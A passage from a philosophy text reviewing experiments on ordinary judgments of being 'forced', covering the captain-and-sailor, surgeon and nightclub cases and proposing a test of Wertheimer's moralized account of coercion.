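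They also asked about the storm, and people were fairly willing to say that it forced the crew to throw cargo overboard (5.4) but not passengers (2.8). Competitive pressure on B is more like a storm than an order. If these results carry over, managers who say that the market forced them to endanger the public will convince few people, and they may convince more by saying that a rival forced them.

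Later studies found the same contrast between the two ways of asking. Phillips and Young, in *Apparent Paradoxes in Moral Reasoning*, told 80 people about an army commander who orders his soldiers to torture prisoners. Participants agreed more that he forced the soldiers (5.5) than that the soldiers were forced by him (4.5). A story about a school bully who makes another boy lie gave a similar result.

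*Sticky situations* (Mandelkern and Phillips, 2018) reports the largest study, which was preregistered and recruited 812 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who first judged the statement that the sailor was forced by the captain gave an average of 76 for cargo and 44 for passengers. When the first statement was that the captain forced the sailor, the averages were 64 and 61, so the morality of the sailor's act made little difference.

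Mandelkern and Phillips doubt that people are contradicting themselves. They argue that when someone draws attention to the captain, listeners consider more of the causes of the sailor's act, and the meaning of "forced" changes slightly. Their evidence is that people who had already judged the statement about the captain rated the statement about the sailor 61 for passengers instead of 44. If they are right, moral considerations are part of the ordinary meaning of "forced". If Young and Phillips are right, those considerations bias people's judgments, and a philosopher should not rely on them to defend a moralized theory.

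These studies mostly vary what the pressured person does. To test the proposal condition, an experiment has to vary whether the person applying the pressure acts wrongly. Young and Phillips came close in one experiment, which asked 40 new participants about a chief of surgery who did not know what the drug would do. When the patient died, people thought this chief had forced the doctor less than a chief who knew the drug was deadly.

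This suggests that ordinary judgments of force respond to how badly the person applying the pressure behaves. But Young and Phillips compared the new participants with people from an earlier experiment instead of assigning everyone at random, and the samples were small. The two chiefs also differed in what they knew, whereas A's lawful and wrongful threats differ in what A has a right to do.

Dougherty's nightclub example would make a better test. Half of the participants could read about the customer who threatens to stay away, and half about the one who threatens to spread lies. In both versions, the owner would stand to lose $1,000 and would give in to the same demand. If both groups were equally willing to say that the owner was forced, "forced" would not be moralized in the way Wertheimer's proposal condition requires. Researchers could also ask whether the owner should keep his word,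 since people might think that both customers forced him but that only the deal with the customer who threatened to lie should be void.
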